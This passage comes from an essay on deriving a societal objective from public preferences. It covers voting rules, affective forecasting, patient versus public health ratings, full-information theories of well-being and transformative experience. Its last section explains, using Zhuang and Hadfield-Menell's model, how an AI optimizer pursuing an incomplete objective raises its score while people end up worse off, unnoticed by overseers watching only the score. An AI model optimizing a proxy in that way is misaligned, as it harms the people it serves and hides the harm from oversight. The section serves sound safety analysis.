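If the choice between rules is a moral one, researchers can also ask the public which rule to use. Moore, Choi and Levine (*Intuitions of Compromise*, 2024) tested whether people prefer compromises with the largest sum or the largest Nash product. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal would help three equal-sized groups by different amounts, for example by lowering the cost of a medical visit, shortening the wait for an appointment or adding years of life. Participants then chose the "best compromise".

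One scenario included a proposal that would save two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1, and another that would save every group $51. The first has the larger sum ($203 compared with $153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 compared with 10,201).

The main experiment had 102 participants in each of four conditions. In the scenarios where the rules disagreed, participants without charts chose the proposal with the largest Nash product in 116 of 216 answers and the one with the largest sum in 37. In the conditions with charts, participants chose the product's proposal in 145 to 165 answers and the sum's in 24 to 38. One of the charts was a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area, but participants who saw it still overwhelmingly chose the proposal with the largest product. In scenarios where the product disagreed with other rules,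 it also did better than a rule that considers only the worst-off group, and better than sums with an inequality penalty of any size.

Participants probably weren't multiplying numbers in their heads, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. They may have disliked proposals that left one group with almost nothing, unless avoiding this would have hurt the others too much. Many also found the numbers hard to understand without charts. In scenarios where the sum and the product recommended the same proposal, participants without charts picked it in only 56 of 132 answers, compared with the 44 we would expect from guessing.

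The wording may also have influenced the result. "Compromise" suggests that everyone should get something, whereas asking which proposal would do the most good might have led more participants to favor the sum. All participants were adults in the United States dividing benefits among strangers, and people may judge differently when they belong to one of the groups.

The two rules also agree most of the time. They disagreed in fewer than 1% of the scenarios that the team could build from the amounts 1, 51 and 101, and in about 17% of scenarios with random amounts. In three existing datasets of moral judgments and opinions, the figure was between 0.7% and about 1.5%. A planner could therefore use either rule for many decisions without much argument. For choices like the one between Leisure and Health, where one option is wonderful for some and terrible for others, the experiment is modest evidence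 that people would want the government to consider more than the average.

### Who should choose the rule

At present, the researcher or engineer who analyzes the data usually chooses the rule, often without noticing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts the instructions, the form of the comparison and the options offered as part of "ballot design". Parties in an election would fight over such details. Methods that avoid ranking preferences also require someone to choose a rule. The team behind the moral graph, for example, had to pick a formula for finding the wisest values.

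Elected officials have a better claim to choose. They may not be able to say what rule they follow, but Pardeshi and colleagues show how to infer it from past decisions. In their example, public health officials deciding whether to close schools during the Covid-19 pandemic had to weigh the safety of vulnerable people against the interests of students and parents. If researchers know how much each decision helped or hurt each group, they can estimate p and the weight officials gave each group. This method could be very useful for holding officials to account, but it would be a poor way to set a goal for the next fifty years, because any biases those officials had would become permanent.

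Citizens could choose the rule themselves, perhaps in an assembly. The assembly would then need a rule for choosing the rule, and a majority might well vote for majority rule. Countries have adopted constitutions despite this regress, usually by requiring broad agreement for the basic rules and less for everyday decisions. An assembly could also work with examples instead of formulas, using the table of three futures to discuss whether a high average makes up for the 35 people who would be miserable in Leisure.

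When the voting rule is chosen probably matters more than who chooses it. An official who has already seen the 100 rankings can justify Leisure by counting first choices, Health by using the Borda count, and Expansion by holding the votes in the right order. If the public agrees on the rule before the survey, nobody can choose it to get a particular result.

Researchers should also publish the results under several rules, as Chambers and colleagues did in Australia, where the same future won under both rules. When the winner changes with the rule, researchers haven't found a societal objective that a planner could simply adopt. The government could then narrow the choice, for example by dropping Expansion if it loses under most rules, and leave the rest to an election, in which voters can at least remove a government whose choice they regret.

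## Whether people would like living in the future they chose

Ines could vote for Leisure, get it, and be less happy than she expected. Her survey answer could also differ from how she would vote in a real election, where the result might change her job. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people predict their feelings correctly, and economists have mostly studied whether people choose as they say they would. Someone can choose as they said they would and still dislike the result, so the two kinds of evidence need separate treatment.

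### Predicting how long feelings last

Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) asked students in Texas about romantic breakups. Students who had never been through one predicted that two months after a breakup their happiness would be 3.89, on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had broken up with someone in the past two months reported an average of 5.42, about the same as those who had never had a breakup.

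These were different people, and those who had broken up may have cared less about relationships to begin with. The team therefore followed the same voters through the 1994 election for governor of Texas, which Ann Richards lost to George W. Bush. Her supporters had predicted that their happiness a month after a defeat would be 4.07, but it was 5.33. The team reached only 25 of the 57 voters again, so the exact size of the error is uncertain.

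Gilbert and colleagues think people neglect their own ability to adapt. After a bad event, people find reasons why it wasn't so bad, or why they never wanted what they lost. They mostly do this without noticing, so they leave it out of their predictions of how they will feel. This process repairs bad moods but doesn't improve good ones, which would explain why people in these studies overestimated the effect of bad events much more than that of good ones. The researchers acknowledge that the bad events may also have seemed bigger than the good ones.

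This difference could matter a great deal when a planner combines people's scores. Of the 100 invented voters who scored the three futures out of ten, 35 gave Leisure only 1. Suppose that whenever people predict a score below 5, their actual experience turns out to be halfway between their prediction and 5. The Nash product, which multiplies everyone's scores together, then changes as follows:

| Future | Using predictions | Using experience |
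|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Health | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Expansion | 5.3 | 5.6 |

Health has the highest score based on people's predictions, but Leisure does based on their experience. The Nash product is especially sensitive to very low scores, which people who neglect adaptation are most likely to get wrong.

### The focusing illusion

People can also misjudge two options by focusing too much on how they differ. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life from −5 to +5. Others predicted how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the other universities.

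Students in California and the Midwest were equally satisfied with their lives. Yet Midwesterners predicted that a student like them would be 0.57 points more satisfied in California, and Californians predicted a gap of 0.64. Californians were much happier with their weather, by about four points for winter. But people seldom think about the weather when they judge their lives as a whole, whereas someone comparing California with Ohio thinks about it at once. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion.

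They began the study because they wanted to know how well people could predict the effect of a changed climate on the well-being of future generations. They suspect that people would exaggerate it. (Their results concern satisfaction with life and say nothing about deaths or failed harvests.)

A short description of a future can lead people to make the same mistake, because it draws their attention to whatever is new. A respondent reading about Expansion thinks about Mars, but someone living in that future who stayed on Earth might go for weeks without thinking about it and worry mainly about their job and a sick parent. Schkade and Kahneman warn that "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think", but add that the problem is less severe for things that really are important. Work takes up a large part of most adults' lives, so people may exaggerate the effect of Leisure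 less than the effect of Expansion.

### How much of the error comes from the question

In a typical forecasting study, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general. After the event, they ask how happy people are without mentioning it. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that people who have just imagined an event take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think about that event. If so, researchers are comparing people's predicted feelings about the event with their later happiness in general.

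The team tested this with 394 students who clearly favored one candidate in the 2008 US presidential election. John McCain's supporters predicted that their happiness would be about 3 out of 9 if Barack Obama won. After he won, those asked about their happiness in general gave much higher ratings, but those asked how happy they were about his victory gave almost exactly the rating they had predicted.

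In another experiment, students predicted how happy they would be in general after an exam. Most got a lower grade than they expected. With the usual wording, these students were 1.94 points happier on a nine-point scale than they had predicted. The gap was only 0.63 among those who first answered two questions that clarified "in general". Levine and colleagues also analyzed 84 earlier studies. The average error was large when researchers asked about general happiness after a delay, and close to zero when they asked about the event immediately after it happened.

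Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had worked on the 1998 study, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They accused Levine's team of leaving out studies that contradicted its claim, misclassifying others, and combining conditions that researchers had designed to have opposite effects. They also thought the results of the new experiments had other possible explanations.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered that the overall pattern survived these corrections. They also reported a new experiment showing how much timing matters. People who read a summary of an article about a child's death rated how bad they would feel after reading the whole article at 4.92 out of 9. People who read the whole article rated how bad they felt at 4.33 immediately afterwards, but at only 2.93 if they watched a neutral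 two-minute video before giving their rating.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. They disagree about the size of the error, and about whether people also misjudge their feelings toward the event itself. The exam experiment seems the most useful evidence because the researchers assigned the question wording at random. Clearer questions removed about two-thirds of the error for students with disappointing grades.

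The right question for a survey about futures depends on what the planner wants to know. Someone who opposes Expansion may correctly predict how angry they will be whenever they read about the cost of a new settlement, but overestimate how often they will think about it. A planner who cares about people's daily well-being should give this anger less weight than the respondent does. If the planner wants to know whether citizens will approve of their society, the anger matters more, because approval is a judgment about the society.

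### What patients know that the public does not

The best long-running test of how well people judge a future from a description comes from medicine. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked members of the public to rate life with various illnesses from descriptions, and asked patients with those illnesses to rate their own lives. In a 1978 study, patients on dialysis rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people estimated it at 0.39.

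Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, investigated why the two groups differ. They compared 49 patients whose kidneys had failed with 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. Most of the patients had to spend about three hours attached to a machine three times a week. Everyone carried a small computer that beeped at random times for a week and asked about their mood at that moment, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They also estimated their moods in various situations:

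| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Remembered from that week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | |

The small difference in measured mood could easily be due to chance. Healthy people expected to be in a bad mood on average if they were on dialysis, but the patients were mostly in good moods. Such a serious error is unusual. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* concludes that people generally predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad.

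Peter Ubel, one of the researchers on the dialysis study, had spent several years investigating possible reasons for the gap. The patients don't seem to have exaggerated their well-being to avoid looking like complainers, since their summaries of the week matched the moods they had reported during it. Healthy people remembered their own week as worse than it was, which could explain a small part of the gap. Riis and colleagues also cite earlier work by Ubel and others that makes a focusing illusion a less plausible explanation in the case of illness. They conclude that the gap exists mainly because healthy people fail to foresee how well patients adapt.

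Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, although those who declined reported similar moods on a short questionnaire. Patients and healthy people could also mean different things by "very pleasant". Riis and colleagues doubt this explains the result, because other research found a larger gap when the scale had clearly defined points. The gap also depends on the illness, as the title of ISPOR's *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life Vary* (2014) indicates, so a planner can't apply the same correction to every condition.

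The patients made a mistake too, overestimating how much happier they would be if they had never been ill. They put their mood in that case well above the mood of the healthy people in the study. Most of the patients had presumably spent many years with working kidneys, so asking people who have lived in both conditions may not be enough to get an accurate comparison.

These findings suggest that respondents who choose Health may overestimate how much it would improve the moods of people who are now ill. But a cure for cancer would also keep people alive, and adapting to illness does not make up for lost years of life. The argument for Health is therefore stronger if it rests on those extra years than if it rests on people's moods.

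### Whose ratings should guide policy

Health economists compare treatments by counting quality-adjusted life years. They multiply the number of years a person lives by a weight for their quality of life, where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health. The two 1978 ratings can favor different programs. Suppose a government can afford either to keep 100 people alive on dialysis for ten years, or to spare 100 other people ten years on dialysis by preventing their kidney failure:

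| Program | Gain using patients' rating | Gain using public's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people alive on dialysis | 560 | 390 |
| Prevent kidney failure | 440 | 610 |

Compared with the public's lower ratings, patients' high ratings of life with their illness strengthen the case for treatments that prolong their lives but weaken the case for curing or preventing the illness. *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation* (Brazier, 2005) examines what such high ratings mean for public spending.

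ISPOR, an organization for health economists, summarizes the arguments for using patients' ratings and for using the public's. Patients' ratings better reflect the experience of being ill, while the public's reflect how society thinks it should divide its resources. Most members of the public also help pay for health care, and any of them might need it later.

According to Brazier, Akehurst and colleagues, in *Should patients have a greater role in valuing health states?*, researchers usually use ratings from the public rather than from patients. They attribute the gap between the two groups' ratings to errors in the descriptions, adaptation and changes in people's standards, among other things. They say that whose ratings to use is ultimately a question of values, but that evidence should inform the decision. Neither group is neutral, since Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *It must be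 awful for them*, found that people's ratings depend partly on how their own health compares with the conditions they are rating.

Some kinds of adaptation seem to be better reasons for a high rating than others. In a 2002 article, the philosopher Paul Menzel and three colleagues listed several forms of adaptation, including new skills, new activities, lowered expectations and denial. A dialysis patient who gives up hiking and comes to love painting has a better life than a healthy person would expect. Another patient may give the same high rating because they have forgotten what it was like to have energy. In *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*, Stolk and van Nooten (2005) argue for looking at how people adapt, not only at how content they end up.

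A reasonable compromise would be to tell the public how patients adapt, including what they have had to give up, before asking for their ratings. The public would keep its say over spending but would rely less on guesses about what illness is like. For Leisure, a researcher could similarly let respondents hear from people who already work two days a week.

### Whether people choose as they say they would

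Even a respondent who predicts their feelings perfectly may answer a survey carelessly or say what sounds good. To test whether this happens, researchers need a real decision that closely resembles the survey question, and such decisions are rare.

Some Swiss towns used to hold secret votes on whether individual immigrants should become citizens, and sent voters a leaflet describing each applicant. In a 2015 study, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared how much features such as an applicant's country of origin, age and education affected these votes with how much they affected answers in a conjoint survey, in which a representative sample of the same population judged imaginary applicants.

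The survey's estimates were close to the effects in the real votes. The best version, which showed two applicants side by side, was within two percentage points on average. This is encouraging for scenario surveys, because voting on an applicant and voting on a future both require people to judge a short description on behalf of their community.

But in many cases voters had only the leaflet to go on, so the survey could give respondents nearly the same information. A real vote on Leisure would follow months of campaigning, with unions, employers and churches all describing it differently. The study also compared what raised or lowered support, and a survey can get that right and still be wrong about whether a majority would vote yes. The match also doesn't show that voters were happy with their decisions afterwards.

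Surveys that ask what people would pay are less accurate. In 2005, the economist James Murphy and colleagues analyzed 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay for something with what they actually paid, using the same method to measure both. At the median, the stated amount was 1.35 times the real one, and in a few cases the difference was far larger. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Asking people to choose between options seemed to reduce it, and there was weak evidence that it was larger for public goods, such as a cleaner environment.

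If people overstated everything by the same proportion, a planner could still trust the order of their preferences, but uneven overstatement can reverse that order. Suppose respondents say they would pay $135 a year in extra tax for Health and $120 for Leisure. If they overstate Health by a factor of 1.35 and Leisure by 1.1, they would really pay $100 for Health and about $109 for Leisure. Respondents who want to look good might well exaggerate Health more, because it sounds more generous than Leisure.

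The Swiss comparison is probably the more relevant of the two to a choice of society, because people would make that choice by voting. A single vote rarely decides anything, so a voter is almost as free as a survey respondent to support what sounds good. The bias in what people say they would pay matters more when the government charges everyone.

### From one change to a whole society

Researchers studying breakups, elections and dialysis could compare people's predictions with reports from others who had lived through the event. Surveys about futures don't allow this comparison. No whole society has lived in Leisure, so nobody can say how wrong Ines and Paul are.

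Most of the people in these studies also adapted to one change while much else in their lives stayed the same. A dialysis patient may still have the same family, home and friends, which probably help. In Leisure, everyone's working week would change at once, along with the institutions that now depend on it. Adapting might be easier because nobody would feel left out, or harder because the places where people now find company could disappear. Evidence on individual patients can't show which effect would be larger.

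The focusing illusion may also be weaker when people compare whole societies. People exaggerate the importance of California's weather because they overlook how much of life is the same in Ohio. If a future changes nearly everything, respondents have fewer similarities to overlook. Their main difficulty is then likely to be imagining the many changes that the description doesn't mention.

People's standards may also change. Someone who grew up in Leisure might call three days of work a week exhausting and rate their life 7 out of 10, when a person from today would rate the same life 9. Some experiences, which the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative, might even change what people care about. If so, predicting how happy people will be would not settle whether today's voters should want that future.

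The direction of one error seems most likely to carry over. People will probably overestimate how miserable they would be in a future they dislike, provided they can adapt to its problems. Schkade and Kahneman note that adaptation has limits. Students in the Midwest were still unhappy with their winters, even though everyone around them was cold too. A planner should therefore be more willing to discount a respondent's fear of boredom in Leisure than a fear of hunger or constant pain.

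### Contentment after the fact

A government would have a weak defense if it said that people will be content once they get used to the new society, because people may come to like an outcome partly because they are stuck with it. Richards's supporters seem to have warmed to Bush partly for this reason. Within a month of the election, their average rating of him as a governor had risen from 2.93 to 3.60 out of 7, though they had not expected to change their minds. He had not yet taken office, so nothing he did as governor could have persuaded them.

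The philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust to what is possible. His example was the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned about people who get used to deprivation. He cited a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect very little, not because they were so much healthier.

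People's preferences can adapt to the future they live in, which can make their contentment useless for choosing between futures. Suppose that after thirty years in Leisure, 80% of people would choose to stay, and the same would be true of Health and Expansion. Whichever future the government picked, most people would later say it had picked well. Their approval would show that people can live with that future, but not that it was better than the other two.

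Dismissing all such contentment would be wrong, though. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that people who treat disabled people's satisfaction as merely adaptive often assume what they need to prove, that disability makes a life worse. The dialysis patients reported good moods during ordinary days, and those moods were good for them however they came about. People's present preferences are adaptive too. Paul grew up in a society that expects adults to work five days a week, and his fear that people in Leisure would drift may partly be a way of accepting that.

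It helps to look at how people came to be content. Their approval of their society means more if they know about the alternatives, can criticize it safely, and could leave or change it. It also means more if other evidence agrees. If people in Leisure said they were happy but drank more and saw their friends less, a government should worry, just as a doctor should have examined the widows.

A regional trial of a shorter working week could apply these tests. Researchers could record people's moods at random moments, as Riis and colleagues did, and compare them with moods in regions that kept the five-day week. At the end, each participant could choose whether to go back to their old hours, with their old job and pay guaranteed. If people stayed when they could easily go back, that would be better evidence that they liked the shorter week than if they had got used to it without having a choice.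 However, they would have tried Leisure only in a country where most other people worked five days a week.

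## Whether a complete description would solve the problem

Many of the doubts raised so far arise because short descriptions leave things out. Ines and Paul rank Leisure differently because the text doesn't say how people would spend their free days, and healthy people misjudge life on dialysis partly because they can't picture how patients adapt. The natural fix is to make the description so complete and vivid that people have nothing left to guess. Their rankings should then depend only on what they value.

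### From Sidgwick to Russell's films

Philosophers have long used this idea to define what is good for a person. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick (1907) considered defining it as what the person would desire if all the consequences of their options were foreseen and "adequately realised in imagination". The person would need what Sidgwick called "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" (quoted in Sobel, 2009, *Subjectivism and Idealization*). Philosophers now call such theories full-information accounts.

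In 1979, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986, Peter Railton added a step by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual, uninformed person to want. This matters because the two may need different things. For example, someone who knows a city perfectly doesn't need a map, but would want their lost self to have one.

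Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, uses a similar idea to explain what AI systems should aim for. He imagines a person watching two films, each showing a life they might lead in enough detail to amount to a virtual experience. The person's preference is whichever life they would choose. Russell doesn't expect anyone to make these films. Machines would learn to predict which life each person would prefer by observing what people do.

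On this view, a survey about Leisure provides only indirect evidence. Russell gives the example of a school leaver whose career counselor offers her "librarian" or "coal miner". She may not know whether she would mind coal dust, how she would make the best of either career, or whether the local mine will stay open. Russell still thinks there is a fact about which film she would choose, just as there is a fact about whether someone who has never tried durian, a notoriously smelly fruit, will like it.

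The argument for complete descriptions has three premises:

1. There is a fact about which of two futures a person would prefer if they fully understood both.
2. Vivid information improves a person's preference without replacing the values behind it.
3. The fully informed preference has authority over the actual one.

If all three are true, a planner should pursue the ranking that people would give after a complete description. Philosophers have disputed each of them.

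### Whether one person can take in both lives

Even a film has to leave things out. If a two-hour film covers an eighty-year life, each year gets 90 seconds, and whoever chooses those seconds frames the life much as a writer does by choosing words. In 1988, David Velleman made the related objection to Brandt that people may respond differently to the same facts in words, pictures or diagrams, so asking for vivid information doesn't settle which response counts.

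Russell expects that viewers would often form a clear preference long before the film was complete. This is plausible when one life is much worse than the other. Hardly anyone would need to see every day of a life with severe dementia to know that they would rather avoid it. But when both lives are good in different ways, as in Leisure and Expansion, the editing could easily determine which one a viewer prefers.

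Suppose instead that a person could live through each life in full. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable, using a first kiss as one example. To compare all the first kisses they might have had, a person would need to experience them one after another, but only the first would be a first kiss. The same problem arises in comparing whole societies. Someone who had lived in Leisure and then tried a five-day week would miss their free days, unlike people who had never had them.

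A person could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but they would still need a single outlook from which to judge the memories. People's outlooks change even within one life, so someone living in Leisure might judge that life differently at twenty than at sixty.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that no one could fully appreciate very different lives from a single outlook. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, illustrates the argument with a choice of ice cream. Choosing peach over licorice leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but someone who decides whether to spend their life paying attention to other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left on which to base a preference.

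Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also suggests a more modest standard, which requires people to know only what they can know about their options. A survey could at least aim for that, but its results would be less authoritative. Two people with the same values might rank Leisure and Expansion differently because one could understand more, or because they saw the films in a different order.

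Sobel himself seems to have become more hopeful. By 2009, he thought accounts based on informed desires were the most plausible available, though he still considered some objections to them serious.

For some pairs of futures, but not others, perhaps there is a fact about which one an informed person would prefer. That may be enough for Russell's main purpose, which is to keep AI from causing a catastrophe. He notes that this only requires adults to recognize a catastrophic future when someone describes it in detail. A planner choosing between Leisure, Health and Expansion needs people to make much finer judgments.

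### Experiences that change the person judging

Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and some change what people care about. Having a first child often does both. L. A. Paul, who called such experiences transformative in a 2014 book, argues that people can't choose them rationally by imagining how good each outcome would be. They can't yet imagine one of the outcomes, and they may judge it by different values once it happens.

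In her best-known example, a person gets the chance to become a vampire. Their friends have all done it and love it, but say that no human can understand what it is like. The person can't tell whether life as a vampire would suit them as they are now, or whether the bite would turn them into someone it suits.

Even perfect foresight would not solve this problem. Suppose that Ines could move to Mars, and that she knows exactly how she would rate each life before and after:

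| | Life on Mars | Her present life |
|---|---|---|
| Ines today | 30 | 60 |
| Ines after ten years on Mars | 80 | 40 |

Ines knows all four numbers, but she still has to decide how much weight to give each row of the table, and she couldn't learn that from a film of Mars, however detailed. Russell (2022) raises the same problem for machines in *If We Succeed*, where he asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has developed the idea of averaging across a person's past, present and future selves. If both rows get equal weight, Mars wins by 55 to 50. If today's values get more than about 57% of the weight, Ines should stay where she is.

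Russell distinguishes updating a preference, which happens when people learn more about what they like, from changing it. A film that felt like ten years on Mars would probably do both. If Ines asked to go to Mars afterwards, nobody could tell from her choice how much she had learned and how much her values had changed.

Russell suggests learning which processes for changing their values people would accept. Many people believe that travel, debate or time alone to think can leave a person with better values, even if nobody can predict what those values will be, but few would say the same of a blow to the head. By this standard, a film that treated all three futures fairly might be acceptable, while one edited by a campaigner for space travel would not. But Russell expects some people to disagree strongly about which processes are neutral, and they would probably disagree about films too.

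L. A. Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. Ines can't know whether she would like Mars, but she can know whether she wants to find out what life there is like and who she would become. This is a reasonable basis for a personal decision, but it is less useful for ranking societies, because both Leisure and Expansion would involve a lot of discovery, and some discoveries are awful. A government that chose a society for this reason would also impose the experiment on millions of people who did not want to take part.

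### Why the informed preference should count

Even if a fully informed Ines had clear preferences, the actual Ines could ask why she should accept them. Rosati argues that the informed self may care about different things. For example, the informed self would need empathy to understand how much it hurts people to hear a friend list their faults, but a person without empathy might not care what that informed self wants for them. Norlin compares this to a person who hates chocolate, who doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them would.

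Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that people's motivations include their ideals about what kind of person to be. On this view, a blunt man who wishes he were kinder already has a reason to listen to his empathetic self. The reply doesn't apply to a man who is happy to be blunt, because he has no such wish.

Full-information accounts usually claim that a person's desires make things good for that person. In 2005, David Enoch raised a different problem by asking why anyone who believes this would want to correct the desires first. People replace the batteries in a watch, by comparison, because they want it to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, they would have no such reason to replace the batteries.

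In his 2009 article, Sobel answers that a misinformed desire isn't really for what the person would get. He gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, so the marriage she wants is not the one she would have. Similarly, Ines may want Leisure because she would see more of her friends. If their free days never matched hers, she would not get the Leisure she wants. Sobel compares informing people to running a careful ice cream tasting, in which people cleanse their palates and try the flavors in different orders. The organizers can see that these steps make the test more accurate without knowing which flavor will win.

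This answer is good when information corrects a mistake, but less so when the information also changes the person's tastes. It also concerns what is good for someone, and a government needs more than that to overrule a vote. Ines could accept that she would choose Health if she were better informed and still insist that officials count the vote she cast.

### The experience machine in reverse

In 1974, Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. A person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Most people say they would refuse to plug in. Nozick concluded that people want more from life than experiences.

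If he is right, Russell's films would leave out something important. A film that reproduced a life from the inside would be identical for someone with real friends and someone in a tank with simulated ones. Viewers would need a caption to know which life they were watching. The person in Wentworth's example who ranked pictures of worlds had the same problem, since the pictures didn't show the genocide.

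Some people may reject a described life because they don't fully accept the story's terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses such failures of imagination, including those that involve moral concerns. For example, a reader may worry about abandoning their family even if the text says the family will be fine. So even when a writer states every relevant detail, readers may still not judge the life described.

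People may also refuse because they are attached to the life they have. Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's summary, a man tells the reader that their entire life so far has been a computer program and asks whether they would like to be unplugged. People should say yes if they care most about reality and no if they care most about keeping their present life.

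The students' answers depended on the life they would return to. Nearly nine in ten chose to stay in the program when their real life was in prison. They split about evenly when the story didn't describe their real life, or described them as rich artists in Monaco.

De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. This would explain why so many people refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it. But about half of the students who knew nothing about the real life chose it over the familiar one, so reality probably mattered to many of them. Others may just have been curious, the motive L. A. Paul recommends.

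Basil Smith criticized the experiments in 2011 because the samples were small and the reversed story treated relationships differently from Nozick's. In the reversed story, leaving the program would mean leaving everyone the person had ever known, so a parent who stays for their children isn't necessarily biased. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Weijers argues that the reversed stories also produce biased answers. He tried to design a fairer version, in which people judged what would be best for a stranger who had already spent time in both the machine and reality. Their answers split almost evenly between the two.

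Researchers could reverse a scenario survey in the same way. Half the respondents would say whether they would exchange today's society for Leisure. The others would imagine they had always lived in Leisure, and say whether they would exchange it for a society with a five-day week. Suppose 40% of the first group and 65% of the second chose Leisure. The starting point would account for a difference of 25 percentage points. The true effect of attachment could be larger, because people who spend a few minutes imagining they grew up in Leisure won't become very attached to it. Health would probably lose some of its lead in a reversed survey, since it benefits from being so similar to the present.

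A planner shouldn't dismiss all attachment as bias. A nurse who loves her ward has a good reason to want it to continue, but a person born in 2080 who has never seen it won't share that reason.

### People who cannot vote yet

Most of the people who would live in Leisure, Health or Expansion have not been born, and each future would contain different people. If adults worked two days a week, many couples would meet at different times and places and have different children. Derek Parfit called the difficulty of judging such choices the non-identity problem. A woman born on Mars in 2150 might exist only because an earlier generation chose Expansion, in which case there would be no film of her life in Leisure to compare with her life on Mars.

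Russell's test therefore can't be applied to her even in principle, because it requires someone who could lead both lives. An impartial viewer could instead watch everyone's life in each future, but would then have to decide how much the number of people matters:

| Future | People | Average rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 8 billion | 7 | 56 billion |
| Expansion | 10 billion | 6 | 60 billion |

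Leisure has the higher average and Expansion the higher total. A viewer who knew everything about all 18 billion lives would still have to decide whether having more people with good lives makes a future better.

Russell thinks the preferences of people not yet born are perhaps the most important complication in treating everyone equally. His machines would keep learning what the people alive at the time want, so no generation's preferences would become permanent. He points out that few people today would want to live by the preferences of ancient Rome, with its slavery and gladiators. But each generation would still influence who is born next and what they learn to want.

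People alive today can try to speak for those who come later. In 2015, organizers in the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to make plans as if they were living in 2060. This may help participants set aside their attachment to the present, but they must guess what people in 2060 will want, and nobody from 2060 can correct them.

A government could also give extra weight to whether later generations can reverse its choice. If people born in Leisure dislike the two-day week, they can vote to lengthen it. Expansion would be much harder to undo once several million people had grown up on Mars, because Earth would be a foreign planet to them.

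## Whether a powerful optimizer can be given the result

Suppose that a government has dealt with all these difficulties as well as it can. It has surveyed people fairly, combined their answers by a rule they accept, and fitted a value function that predicts their choices between described futures. It now gives this function to an AI system that can search millions of plans for the one with the highest score. The outcome could still be terrible, and the argument for this has four steps:

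1. The fitted function is accurate at best for futures similar to the ones people compared.
2. A powerful optimizer considers futures that are very different from those.
3. Among these unfamiliar futures, the highest scorers tend to be ones that the function overrates.
4. An optimizer that pursues the score hard enough can therefore leave people worse off than if it had done nothing.

### When the objective leaves something out

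*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and limited resources to divide between them. A robot is given an objective that counts only some of these attributes, and keeps changing the world to raise its score.

For example, suppose a society can divide 10 units of resources between health (x) and personal freedom (y). The true value of the result is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The society starts with 4 units of each and 2 units unused. The optimizer's objective counts only health:

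| Health | Freedom | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The optimizer first puts the unused resources into health, which makes people better off. Then it starts taking resources from freedom. People are better off than at the start until health reaches 9, and worse off after that. The score rises the whole way, so an official watching only the score would not notice the harm.

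Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work through a similar example about a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their objective includes only two of these. Optimizing for any two eventually leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

This provably happens under two conditions. Pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If that attribute can fall without limit, the loss is unlimited. In the example, freedom can't fall below zero, so the true value can't fall below 3.16.

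People who compare whole futures may take freedom into account by filling in details that the descriptions leave out. But most respondents probably imagined about as much freedom as they have now, both when they read about Health and when they read about Leisure. If freedom was the same in every future they compared, a function could predict all of their choices correctly and still give freedom no weight.

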